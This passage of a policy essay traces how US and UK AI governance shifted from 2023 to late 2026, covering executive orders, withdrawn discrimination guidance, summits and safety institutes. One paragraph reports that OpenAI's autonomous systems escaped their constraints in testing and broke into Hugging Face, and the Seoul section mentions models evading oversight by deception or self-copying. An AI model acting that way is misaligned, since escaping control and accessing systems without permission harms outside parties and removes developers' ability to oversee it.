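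Vought probably kept so much because the AI in Government Act of 2020, which Trump signed, required a memorandum of this kind. Trump also issued an order on trustworthy government AI in December 2020, and Vought cites both. The protections based on policies from Trump's first term lasted better than the ones Biden added.

### The withdrawal of guidance on discrimination

The documents produced under Biden's order for private landlords and employers had no comparable protection. On 21 January 2025 Trump revoked Executive Order 11246, which had banned discrimination by federal contractors since 1965. This removed the legal basis for the Labor Department's guidance on AI in contractors' hiring. Within a week the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the laws against job discrimination, had removed its own guidance on hiring software from its website.

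In May the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, including a 2024 opinion on background checks like those landlords buy. In September the housing department withdrew a batch of fair-housing guidance, apparently including its 2024 document on tenant screening.

Trump's order of 23 April 2025 on disparate impact probably mattered more than any of these withdrawals. Disparate-impact liability is the rule that a neutral-looking policy can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, as the renters argued in their case against SafeRent. Trump told agencies to give such cases low priority and to review those already open. He argued that the rule pushes employers to balance their workforce by race to avoid being sued.

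Civil rights lawyers reply that software seldom leaves evidence of intent. A landlord who uses a screening tool may never have thought about race, and the difference in rejection rates may be all an applicant can show. Existing law also addresses part of Trump's objection, because unequal results alone do not decide a case. An executive order can't repeal the Fair Housing Act, so rejected applicants can still sue. But they can no longer expect the federal government's help, which matters most to people who cannot pay a lawyer.

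In July 2025 Trump set out the administration's own idea of bias in AI in an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and politically neutral, and not to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Its examples of biased AI include an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures.

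This complaint concerns a present harm, the output of products already in use, and it is reasonable as far as accuracy goes. But the order covers only language models, so it does not apply to most of the scoring systems used to decide who gets a flat or a benefit. Critics also worried that a supplier who wants to keep a government contract would treat the administration's opinions as neutral.

On the same day, the White House published the AI Action Plan that Executive Order 14179 had called for. Under the plan, NIST was to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. Removing them could not change anyone's legal duties, because the framework is voluntary, but many companies use it to decide which risks to look for. The plan also ordered a review of the Federal Trade Commission's investigations and settlements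 to find any that unduly burdened AI. In December the commission cancelled its 2024 settlement with Rytr, a company it had accused of offering a writing tool that made fake product reviews easy to generate.

### The Take It Down Act

Federal protection against one present harm, the publication of intimate images without consent, became far stronger under Trump than it had been under Biden. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes publishing such images a crime, including those fabricated with AI. Offenders can go to prison for up to two years, or three if the victim is a minor. Online platforms had a year to set up a process for removing the images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty.

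Biden's order had produced only a technical report on the subject. The Act now lets a student demand the removal of a sexual image of her that a classmate fabricated. It also covers threats to publish such images, so it applies to the abusive partner Harris described in her London speech.

The House passed the bill by 409 votes to 2, and the first lady, Melania Trump, campaigned for it. Digital rights groups supported its aim but feared the removal process, because a platform that has two days to decide, and faces penalties only for leaving an image up, has an incentive to delete lawful material too. Trump gave their criticism some support when he told Congress that he planned to use the law himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online.

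### The AI Safety Institute under new names

The US AI Safety Institute survived the revocation because it did not depend on Biden's order, but its priorities soon changed. In March 2025 WIRED reported that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its research agreement with the institute's outside partners and added a request to reduce "ideological bias". On 3 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

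Lutnick nevertheless gave the centre much of the institute's old work. Under voluntary agreements with developers, it would test their models for what he called demonstrable risks, such as help with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It would also look for hidden weaknesses in foreign models. Its job no longer included the guidance on discrimination and privacy that Harris had promised in 2023.

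The Action Plan went further. It warned that the most powerful models might soon create new national security risks, and it called for the centre to evaluate models for these risks together with the companies. It also called for research on controlling AI systems and understanding how they reach their answers, both of which matter for loss of control.

On biosecurity, Trump had ordered officials in May to revise or replace Biden's framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA. The plan proposed to enforce screening at every institution that receives federal research money, whereas Biden's framework had relied largely on suppliers to report their own compliance.

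By November 2026 the centre had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expected members of Congress to ask what model evaluations the centre was still doing and how changes in its leadership and staff had affected its independence.

### Whether the two halves fared differently

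| Measure of 2023–24 | Concern | Fate | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on models above 10^26 operations | Catastrophic risk | Ended | Lapsed with the order on 20 January 2025 |
| Framework for screening synthetic DNA orders | Catastrophic risk | Sent for rewriting | Trump ordered a revision or replacement in May 2025 |
| Testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Mainly catastrophic risk | Continued | Remained voluntary |
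| US AI Safety Institute | Both | Renamed twice | Kept weapons and cyber testing, lost its work on discrimination |
| Rules for the government's own AI (M-24-10) | Mainly present harms | Rewritten | M-25-21 kept testing and appeals, dropped the comparison between groups |
| Rules for buying AI (M-24-18) | Both | Rewritten | Replaced by M-25-22 |
| Guidance on contractors' hiring software | Present harms | Ended | Trump revoked the 1965 order behind it |
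| Guidance on tenant screening | Present harms | Ended | Agencies withdrew it, but the statutes remain |
| Report on labelling and intimate deepfakes | Present harms | Overtaken | Congress passed the Take It Down Act |

The first provision to end was the reporting duty, the only one that compelled leading developers to tell the government about their models. The rules for the government's own AI, which were the strongest protection against present harms, survived in a weaker form. Trump therefore did not simply keep the provisions on catastrophic risk and discard those on present harms.

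The two halves differ more in what officials thought of their aims. The administration disliked compulsory reporting but agreed that the government should know whether a model can help to build a weapon, so it continued voluntary testing. On discrimination, it rejected both the aim and the method, at least where the evidence was a difference in outcomes. A later government would inherit a federal body that already tests frontier models, but would have to rewrite the guidance before it could act on biased hiring software.

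This doesn't show that concern about catastrophe pushed out concern about discrimination. Trump was attacking diversity policies in universities, the army and the civil service at the same time, and he would presumably have gone after the guidance on hiring even if nobody had worried about AI and bioweapons. The Take It Down Act also makes it harder to treat present harms as a single political cause. A fabricated sexual image has an identifiable victim, and voters of both parties want it removed, but Republicans and Democrats disagree about whether unequal outcomes are evidence of discrimination.

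### The case for the reversal and the replies

One reason Trump gave for the reversal, in Executive Order 14179, was that AI had to be free of "engineered social agendas". This probably refers to passages such as section 2(d) of Biden's order, which tied AI policy to "advancing equity and civil rights" (AGORA, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, 2023). The objection is at least relevant to those passages, but it does not apply to the reporting duty, which did not even require companies to disclose discriminatory outputs.

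Trump also argued that regulation would slow American companies down. In a later order he called Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry". That is hard to believe of the reporting rule, which the Commerce Department had expected to affect very few companies and take little of their time. A better version of the argument is that a duty to report could grow into a duty to ask permission. Some of Biden's supporters wanted that, though Biden never proposed it.

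The administration's main reason was competition with China. Vice President JD Vance had taken a similar message to the Paris summit in February 2025, and Trump's officials were still using it late in 2026. The intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first" is high, as quoted in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). Critics can accept this and still want companies to report to the government, because a government in a race has good reason to know what its own companies have built and how well they guard it.

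According to Khaleej Times, Trump also said that federal law enforcement could deal with bad actors who misuse AI. Defenders of Biden's order had made a similar argument about discrimination, which existing statutes already covered. The argument works for a criminal who uses a chatbot to commit fraud but is weak when an AI system does damage that nobody intended, as happened in the summer of 2026.

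### The turn of 2026

Trump had begun to change course before then. On 2 June 2026 he signed an order that created a voluntary process for the government to review the national security risks of advanced AI systems before their release (Williams, *Trump's new AI executive order*, 2026). It asked companies to give the government up to 30 days for this review (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The rest of the order dealt with cybersecurity and the prosecution of cybercrime, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (*White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

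Biden had required companies to submit the results of their own tests. Trump now went further in one respect by asking companies to let officials examine the models directly, but companies could refuse.

In July, OpenAI's autonomous systems escaped their constraints during testing and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Further incidents followed. These fell far short of the complete loss of control that Sunak had called very unlikely in 2023, and OpenAI could still shut its systems down. But AI systems had acted against their developer's intentions and harmed an outside company. The discussion paper for Bletchley had called catastrophic loss of control hypothetical, and officials now had a small real case to consider.

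Trump and six companies responded on 29 September with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI and a co-founder of OpenAI, as listed in Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Each company promised four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
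- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed

*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), an article on the conservative website The Western Journal, quoted the accord at length. The harms it names involve cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The companies also promise that their models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", clearly in response to the summer's incidents.

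The four commitments do not mention discrimination, fraud, privacy, deepfakes or jobs. The broader voluntary commitments that seven companies made to Biden in July 2023 included tests for bias and research on societal risks. Five of the six firms in the accord had made those earlier commitments, either in July or with a second group in September 2023.

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

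External audits still improve on 2023, when developers mostly judged their own models. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that there is no common auditor or agreed testing method, so two companies could pass audits of very different difficulty. The signatories conceded that it might one day make sense to turn these steps into law.

On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and gave officials 60 days to propose a federal definition. Researchers usually use the term for a system far more capable than any human. Applied literally, Trump's order would also cover a program that sorts benefit claims, making it harder to tell from a policy's title whether it concerns the most advanced systems or everyday software.

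A few days earlier, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported. Beijing called the latter simply an AI dialogue. Under this modest arrangement, the two countries would tell each other about accidents and keep talking. On 29 September, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing the technology, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

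On 4 October Trump put Clayton in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. Cybernews reported that the group had 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities. It was also to review how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents, and to recommend better responses "under existing authorities". That wording suggests that nobody expected the group to ask for new laws.

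The group will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence* (2026). Its report could cover present harms as a result of these consultations or the trade commission's work on consumer fraud. None of the group's named leaders comes from the departments responsible for labour, housing or health. The choice of Clayton has a strong national security dimension, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*.

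The companies met officials again on 3 December and agreed to some dates for carrying out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and their board committees "will aim to" meet by the same day. If a company misses a date, the White House can complain but cannot penalize it.

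### State laws and the attempt to override them

While the federal government withdrew, states kept passing laws on both kinds of harm. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the best-known law on present harms. It required developers and users of AI in areas such as jobs, housing and lending to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, assess their systems and let people appeal decisions. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold Biden had used. The largest developers must publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state, usually within 15 days.

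Technology companies wanted Congress to stop state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the case made by one of their trade associations, which counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. The association estimated that a single national rule would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the figure depends almost entirely on the association's own assumptions. The underlying complaint is fair, since a start-up may struggle to follow dozens of different laws. But on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

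Trump tried another way on 11 December 2025 with Executive Order 14365, which Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, an annotated page of the US Code, reprints in full. He told the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" state AI laws, and states with such laws would lose some federal broadband money. According to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025), California had the most to lose because it had passed more AI regulations than any other state since 2016.

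Colorado's was the only state law Trump criticised by name. He claimed that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to "produce false results". This could happen if a developer altered accurate predictions to equalise results across groups, but Colorado required only reasonable care, not equal results. The order also threatened laws like California's, because it required the Commerce Department to look for laws that might unconstitutionally compel companies to disclose information. But Trump told his advisers to leave child safety laws and states' rules for their own use of AI out of the national standard they were drafting.

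Executive orders cannot override state law by themselves. Alan Butler, the head of the privacy group EPIC, said this repeatedly in 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC also described the White House's March 2026 proposals for a national law as "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal law already displaces laws like Colorado's where they conflict, and EPIC replied that the commission had no such power.

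Butler may well be right about the law, but Colorado had already yielded to pressure. xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over its Act, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notices to the public. The original Act had never taken effect. No court had ruled on the lawsuits, so it remained unsettled whether the federal government was entitled to apply that pressure.

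The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, covers only developers who train frontier models using more than 10^26 operations. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan announced a change that would let stronger state laws stand. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill would also preserve generally applicable laws and states' rules for organisations that use AI, so a state could still regulate a landlord's screening software.

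### The midterm elections

By then the November 2026 elections had given the Democrats majorities in both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). AI was a bigger issue in the campaign than it had been in 2024. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cited an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice.

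Candidates talked mostly about harms that were present or close at hand. WilmerHale lists job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Biden's order had dealt with job losses at some length but hardly at all with the other two. Discrimination was less prominent in the campaign, although Crowell & Moring expected the new majorities to press for laws on civil rights and workers' welfare as well as on frontier safety.

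The Democrats take over in January 2027 without the two-thirds of both houses needed to override a veto, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Any AI law will therefore need Trump's consent or the votes of a good number of Republicans. Rules for frontier developers already have a Republican sponsor in Obernolte, and child safety is one of the few subjects on which Trump has said he would leave state laws alone. A federal law against algorithmic discrimination would need Trump's signature, and he has spent two years arguing against the idea.

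## How later summits and the UK changed the balance

The governments at Bletchley promised to meet again in 2024, and the summits continued after Sunak and Biden left office. South Korea and Britain held the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, France held the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. None of these three summits had "safety" in its title. Switzerland plans to host the next one in Geneva in 2027.

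| Summit | Stated aims | Harms and risks named | Main commitments | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Chemical and biological weapons, AI that evades human oversight, digital divides | Work on thresholds for severe risk; company safety frameworks | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU; 16 companies |
| Paris, 2025 | Access, trust, innovation, good jobs, sustainability and cooperation | False information, market concentration, inequality, energy use | A platform for public-interest AI; observatories on energy and jobs | 57 states and several international bodies, without the US or UK |
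| New Delhi, 2026 | Sharing AI's benefits, under seven "pillars" | Unequal access, insecure systems, energy use | Voluntary sharing of tools and resources | 91 countries and organisations, including the US, UK and China |

All the commitments in the table are voluntary.

### Seoul and its three aims

Sunak co-hosted the Seoul summit with South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol. According to MLex's *AI Seoul Summit participants adopt Seoul Declaration, pledge commitment to responsible AI* (2024), Yoon proposed in his opening remarks that safety, innovation and inclusiveness should be the values that guide AI. On 21 May the leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted them as "inter-related goals" in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024).

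The new aims gave governments with little interest in frontier risk something to support. Innovation appealed to countries that wanted their own AI industry. Inclusivity mainly meant that everyone should share AI's benefits, as the hosts had explained beforehand in the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park*. This might lead to cheaper computing power for a start-up in Nairobi or a chatbot that works well in Swahili, but it would do little for a British job applicant rejected by biased software. The leaders promised to protect human rights and privacy. But although the Bletchley signatories had called for "bias mitigation", neither the leaders' text nor the ministers' statement the next day mentions bias or discrimination.

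The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) begins its section on safety with a promise to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks", including those of systems already in use. Harris had used almost the same words in London six months earlier. But the ministers' specific plans concern severe risks from frontier models. They said such risks could come from a model able to give an armed group meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. On the second, the Bletchley Declaration had referred only to "unintended issues of control".

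The ministers planned to identify thresholds above which a risk would be severe unless somebody reduced it. The UK government presented this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds of this kind. Unlike the threshold of 10^26 training operations in Biden's order, these would depend on what a model can do, so a small model that gave a terrorist real help would cross one and a huge but harmless model would not. The ministers left the hard part, deciding how much help counts, for later. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contains no thresholds. China signed neither of the Seoul texts.

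### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day of the Seoul summit. AGORA's copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists OpenAI, Google, Meta and other American firms, as well as Mistral AI of France, Samsung of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China. Each company promised that before the Paris summit it would publish a safety framework setting out which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do about them.

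Suppose a company decides that it could not tolerate a model that enabled someone with no scientific training to produce a known pathogen. If tests show that a new model gives that much help, the company must apply the safeguards in its framework, such as training the model to refuse or guarding its weights more closely, and check whether the remaining risk is below the threshold. If no safeguard is enough, it has promised not to develop or deploy the model.

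This went beyond the voluntary commitments of July 2023, which did not require a company to withhold a dangerous model. But each company sets its own threshold, runs its own tests and judges whether its safeguards work, and it has a strong commercial reason to decide that they do. Governments and outside evaluators give input "as appropriate".

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised less on present harms than seven of the largest American developers had promised Biden in 2023. They agreed to help users recognise AI-generated sound and images and to prioritise research on societal risks. They also committed to red-teaming against "severe and novel threats", but not to anything like the bias tests in the 2023 commitments.

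There were early reasons to doubt that companies would keep such promises. Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited a Politico report from that April that three of four major developers had not yet given the British institute the access to unreleased models they had agreed to at Bletchley. Companies did better on the Seoul promise to publish frameworks, which many had met by the Paris summit. More organisations had also signed the Seoul commitments by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

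The frameworks were weak. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded those of twelve developers and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word. The median score was about 18 per cent, while a company that copied its rivals' best practice on every point would have scored 54 per cent. The gap suggests that firms could have promised much more without inventing anything new, though low marks on a demanding scale do not prove that a company is careless. California's 2025 law on frontier AI has since given such frameworks some legal weight.

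### Paris and the shift to "action"

President Emmanuel Macron wanted a much bigger and more optimistic event than Bletchley. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that it drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries and that France announced investments of more than €109 billion. The "action" in the summit's name mainly meant adopting AI and building an industry around it.

The final text, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has six priorities:

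- making AI accessible, to narrow digital divides
- keeping it open, ethical, safe and trustworthy
- encouraging innovation while avoiding market concentration
- shaping its effects on work for the better
- making it environmentally sustainable
- coordinating international governance

Nine countries, including France, Germany, India and Kenya, founded a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and wanted a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

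Vance spoke at the summit on 11 February. He noted that an earlier summit had "AI safety" in its title and said he would talk about AI opportunity instead. He dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*). Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists the administration's four priorities as keeping American AI the world's "gold standard", avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI, and making AI good for workers.

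Vance acknowledged that some safety concerns remained but argued that governments had to focus on opportunity. This resembles the displacement argument, with opportunity in place of present harms. His argument gives governments a reason to avoid clumsy rules that can hold back a useful industry, but it does not show that the dangers discussed at Bletchley were less likely or less serious than people there had thought.

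Vance talked about two present harms, bias and lost jobs. By bias he meant political slant and censorship, much as Trump did in his later order on "woke AI", rather than the unequal treatment of tenants or job applicants. Like many critics of Bletchley, he also suspected that established companies ask for safety rules to keep out competitors. The Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green took these points seriously in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, but doubted that the administration would act on them. They thought that fairness between companies would require vigorous competition law, and that AI that was good for workers would require strong labour protections and unions. The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, was far more favourable. Its *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised him for rejecting cautious European-style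 regulation.

### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

The Law Gazette noted that the United States gave no official reason for refusing to sign the Paris statement. According to CSIS, American officials disliked its emphasis on multilateral action and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. This explanation fits Vance's speech and Trump's first orders well.

A spokesman for Keir Starmer, the Labour prime minister since July 2024, explained Britain's decision. He said the government agreed with much of the statement but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with the challenge AI poses to national security. According to Newsday (2025), the spokesman said the decision was "not about the U.S."

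Not everyone believed this. Tasioulas and his colleagues thought the refusal came partly from a wish to stay close to Washington and partly from an existing British preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggested that the refusal could be a way to protect what Bletchley had started. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, took the opposite view in the title of its *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025). The charity works on misinformation, one of the few harms the statement named.

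Three days later, the government renamed its AI institute to emphasise security, which was at least consistent with the reason it had given. This doesn't rule out American influence, because an emphasis on security would also have pleased the US government.

Of the 28 countries that agreed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey are also missing from the published list of Paris signatories, which includes China. A missing name does not prove that a government refused to sign.

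### Whether Paris moved toward present harms

The word "risks" appears once in the Paris statement, where the signatories promise to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", which roughly means the reliability of what people read and see. The statement does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The signatories praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits and note the voluntary commitments made there, so CSIS exaggerated a little when it suggested that the concept of safety had disappeared from the official documents. But the signatories added no new commitment on catastrophic risk.

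The statement took up several subjects that the trade unions and campaigners behind the 2023 open letter had wanted at Bletchley, including work, the power of large companies and consumer protection. Tasioulas and his colleagues therefore welcomed it as a move away from talk of existential threats. However, it does not mention discrimination, policing or wrongly denied benefits. Its commitments on work are to study the subject, and an observatory that counts job cuts can't help someone whose employer has dismissed her on an algorithm's decision.

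The Paris summit therefore adopted some of the language of present concerns, but its practical business was investment. It offers a rough test of the idea that catastrophic risk had crowded out present harms. The hosts had moved catastrophic risk to the side events, which left governments room to agree firm commitments on discrimination or wrongful arrest, but they did not. Paris was only one summit, held three weeks after a change of president in Washington, but it suggests that many governments had been reluctant to accept international duties on present harms for reasons that had little to do with extinction.

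People who prioritized catastrophic risk were even more unhappy. They had accepted that France would have other priorities but expected it to respect the process begun at Bletchley, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the statement because it was so vague. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" and wanted the next one to focus on the risks of AI, the economic changes AI would bring and the need for democracies to keep their lead.

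### New Delhi

India did not take Amodei's advice. It organised its summit, held from 16 to 21 February 2026, around who would benefit from AI, and presented it as the first in the global south. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) opens with a Sanskrit motto about the welfare and happiness of all, and its preamble states that AI will fulfil its promise only if humanity shares the benefits.

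The New Delhi declaration is mainly about development. Its seven pillars, or "chakras", cover access to AI resources, economic growth, science, skills and social empowerment, as well as secure, trustworthy and energy-efficient systems. A government that wants AI for its farmers or clinics but cannot afford the computing power could find much of it useful. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) describes the principles as voluntary.

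On safety, the signatories stressed security and trust, and noted a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. It could hold both tests for biased lending and tests for whether a model helps with cyberattacks, but no one has to use them. The signatories also described the AI they wanted as inclusive and human-centric, but they gave human rights no pillar of their own and created no new way for people harmed by a welfare algorithm to complain.

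Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) also covered separate promises by companies, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The companies agreed to share anonymised data on how people use AI, so that governments can plan for its effects on jobs, and to improve the testing of models in different languages and cultures. Better testing across languages could help with both catastrophic risk and present harms. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Hindi, and a model that is accurate in English may give a Tamil speaker bad medical advice. Unlike in Seoul, the companies did not promise to withhold a model.

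The declaration appeared late on Saturday 21 February, a day later than expected. Bhavsar's *88 Countries Adopt New Delhi Declaration On Trusted, Resilient & Efficient AI* (2026) lists the United States, China, the EU and the UK among the signatories. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within three days, bringing the total from 88 to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The total includes international organisations as well as countries, which helps to explain why published counts differ slightly.

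America's signature is less surprising than it looks after Paris, because the text evidently committed its signatories to little. That same week, Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), from a newsletter by the online education company DeepLearning.AI, described the summit as a shift away from "theoretical hazards". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about loss of control, saw some value in there being any commitments, but wanted countries to build binding law on them. People who cared more about the distribution of power were also divided. Fortune (2026) reported that many had hoped the summit would stop a few American and Chinese companies from keeping most of AI's benefits, and that some left with "mixed feelings" because it produced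 more investment than binding commitments.

### From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

Britain narrowed the task of its AI Safety Institute in early 2025. On 14 February Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal uses of AI.

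Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change. This was mostly true, since its testers had concentrated on dangerous capabilities from the start, but in early 2024 the institute had also described a bias test, which checked whether models gave different career advice to different kinds of people. Its 2023 remit had included bias too, so the government was withdrawing a promise even if it was cancelling few projects.

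The government kept the institute working mainly on harms that involve a criminal or an enemy, which included present harms such as fraud and child sexual abuse as well as catastrophic risks. Racial bias in lending fell outside the institute's priorities, because a lender whose software rejects too many Black applicants usually intends no harm and threatens nobody's security. The institute continued to study loss of control, although "security" describes that subject poorly, because an AI system can escape its developer's control without any human attacker. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million programme of alignment research with partners from several countries.

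The institute also kept studying AI's effects on society. In December 2025 its researchers published a large study of political persuasion in the journal *Science*, based on conversations between almost 77,000 British people and 19 language models. The methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate. The same month, the institute published a report on trends in frontier AI that covered biology, cyberattacks and self-replication, as well as people's use of chatbots for emotional support. About a third of the British adults it surveyed had used AI for this purpose. Misinformation and emotional dependence are not obviously matters of national security, so the institute's work remained broader than its new name suggests.

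The Ada Lovelace Institute criticised the decision to leave bias out of the AI Security Institute's work, partly because it feared the public would lose confidence in AI if the government's main testing body ignored unfair treatment. A defender could reply that Britain had equality and data protection regulators for such cases, while hardly anyone else in government could test whether a model would help someone make a weapon. Ian Hogarth, the AI Security Institute's chair, said its focus had been on security from the beginning.

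The defence is reasonable if those regulators have the skills and money to examine AI, and the £10 million that Sunak's government had offered them in 2024 was a modest start. The institute also had early access to the most advanced models, which the regulators lacked. An equality regulator can investigate a complaint about a hiring tool, but it rarely gets to examine the underlying model before thousands of employers start to use it.

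CSIS treated the change to the UK institute as part of a general retreat from safety, and the United States renamed its own institute less than four months later. But RUSI counted the UK institute's work among the reasons for hope after the Paris summit. RUSI had the better case on catastrophic risk, because the institute kept testing AI models for weapons-related abilities, cyber skills and control, with strong support.

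### British law by late 2026

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the "handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models and, in the same sentence, a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. The ban became law first, through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which made it an offence to create such an image of an adult without consent or to ask someone else to create one. The offence came into force in February 2026. Sharing these images was already a crime, so the new law let police act before an image was shared.

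The same Act loosened protection against another present harm by giving organisations more freedom to let software alone make decisions with serious effects on people. Previously, they could do so only in limited circumstances. The Act requires them to tell the person affected, let her contest the decision and provide a human review if she asks for one. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. The safeguards resemble those in the American Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights but, unlike the Blueprint, are binding. However, they depend on the person affected noticing a mistake and objecting to it.

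The government did not introduce the promised bill on frontier models. The King's Speech of July 2024 mentioned the aim but named no bill, and ministers then postponed it several times. The government's AI policy update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. Britain thus had one of the world's best-equipped bodies for testing advanced models, but still no law requiring developers to submit models to it.

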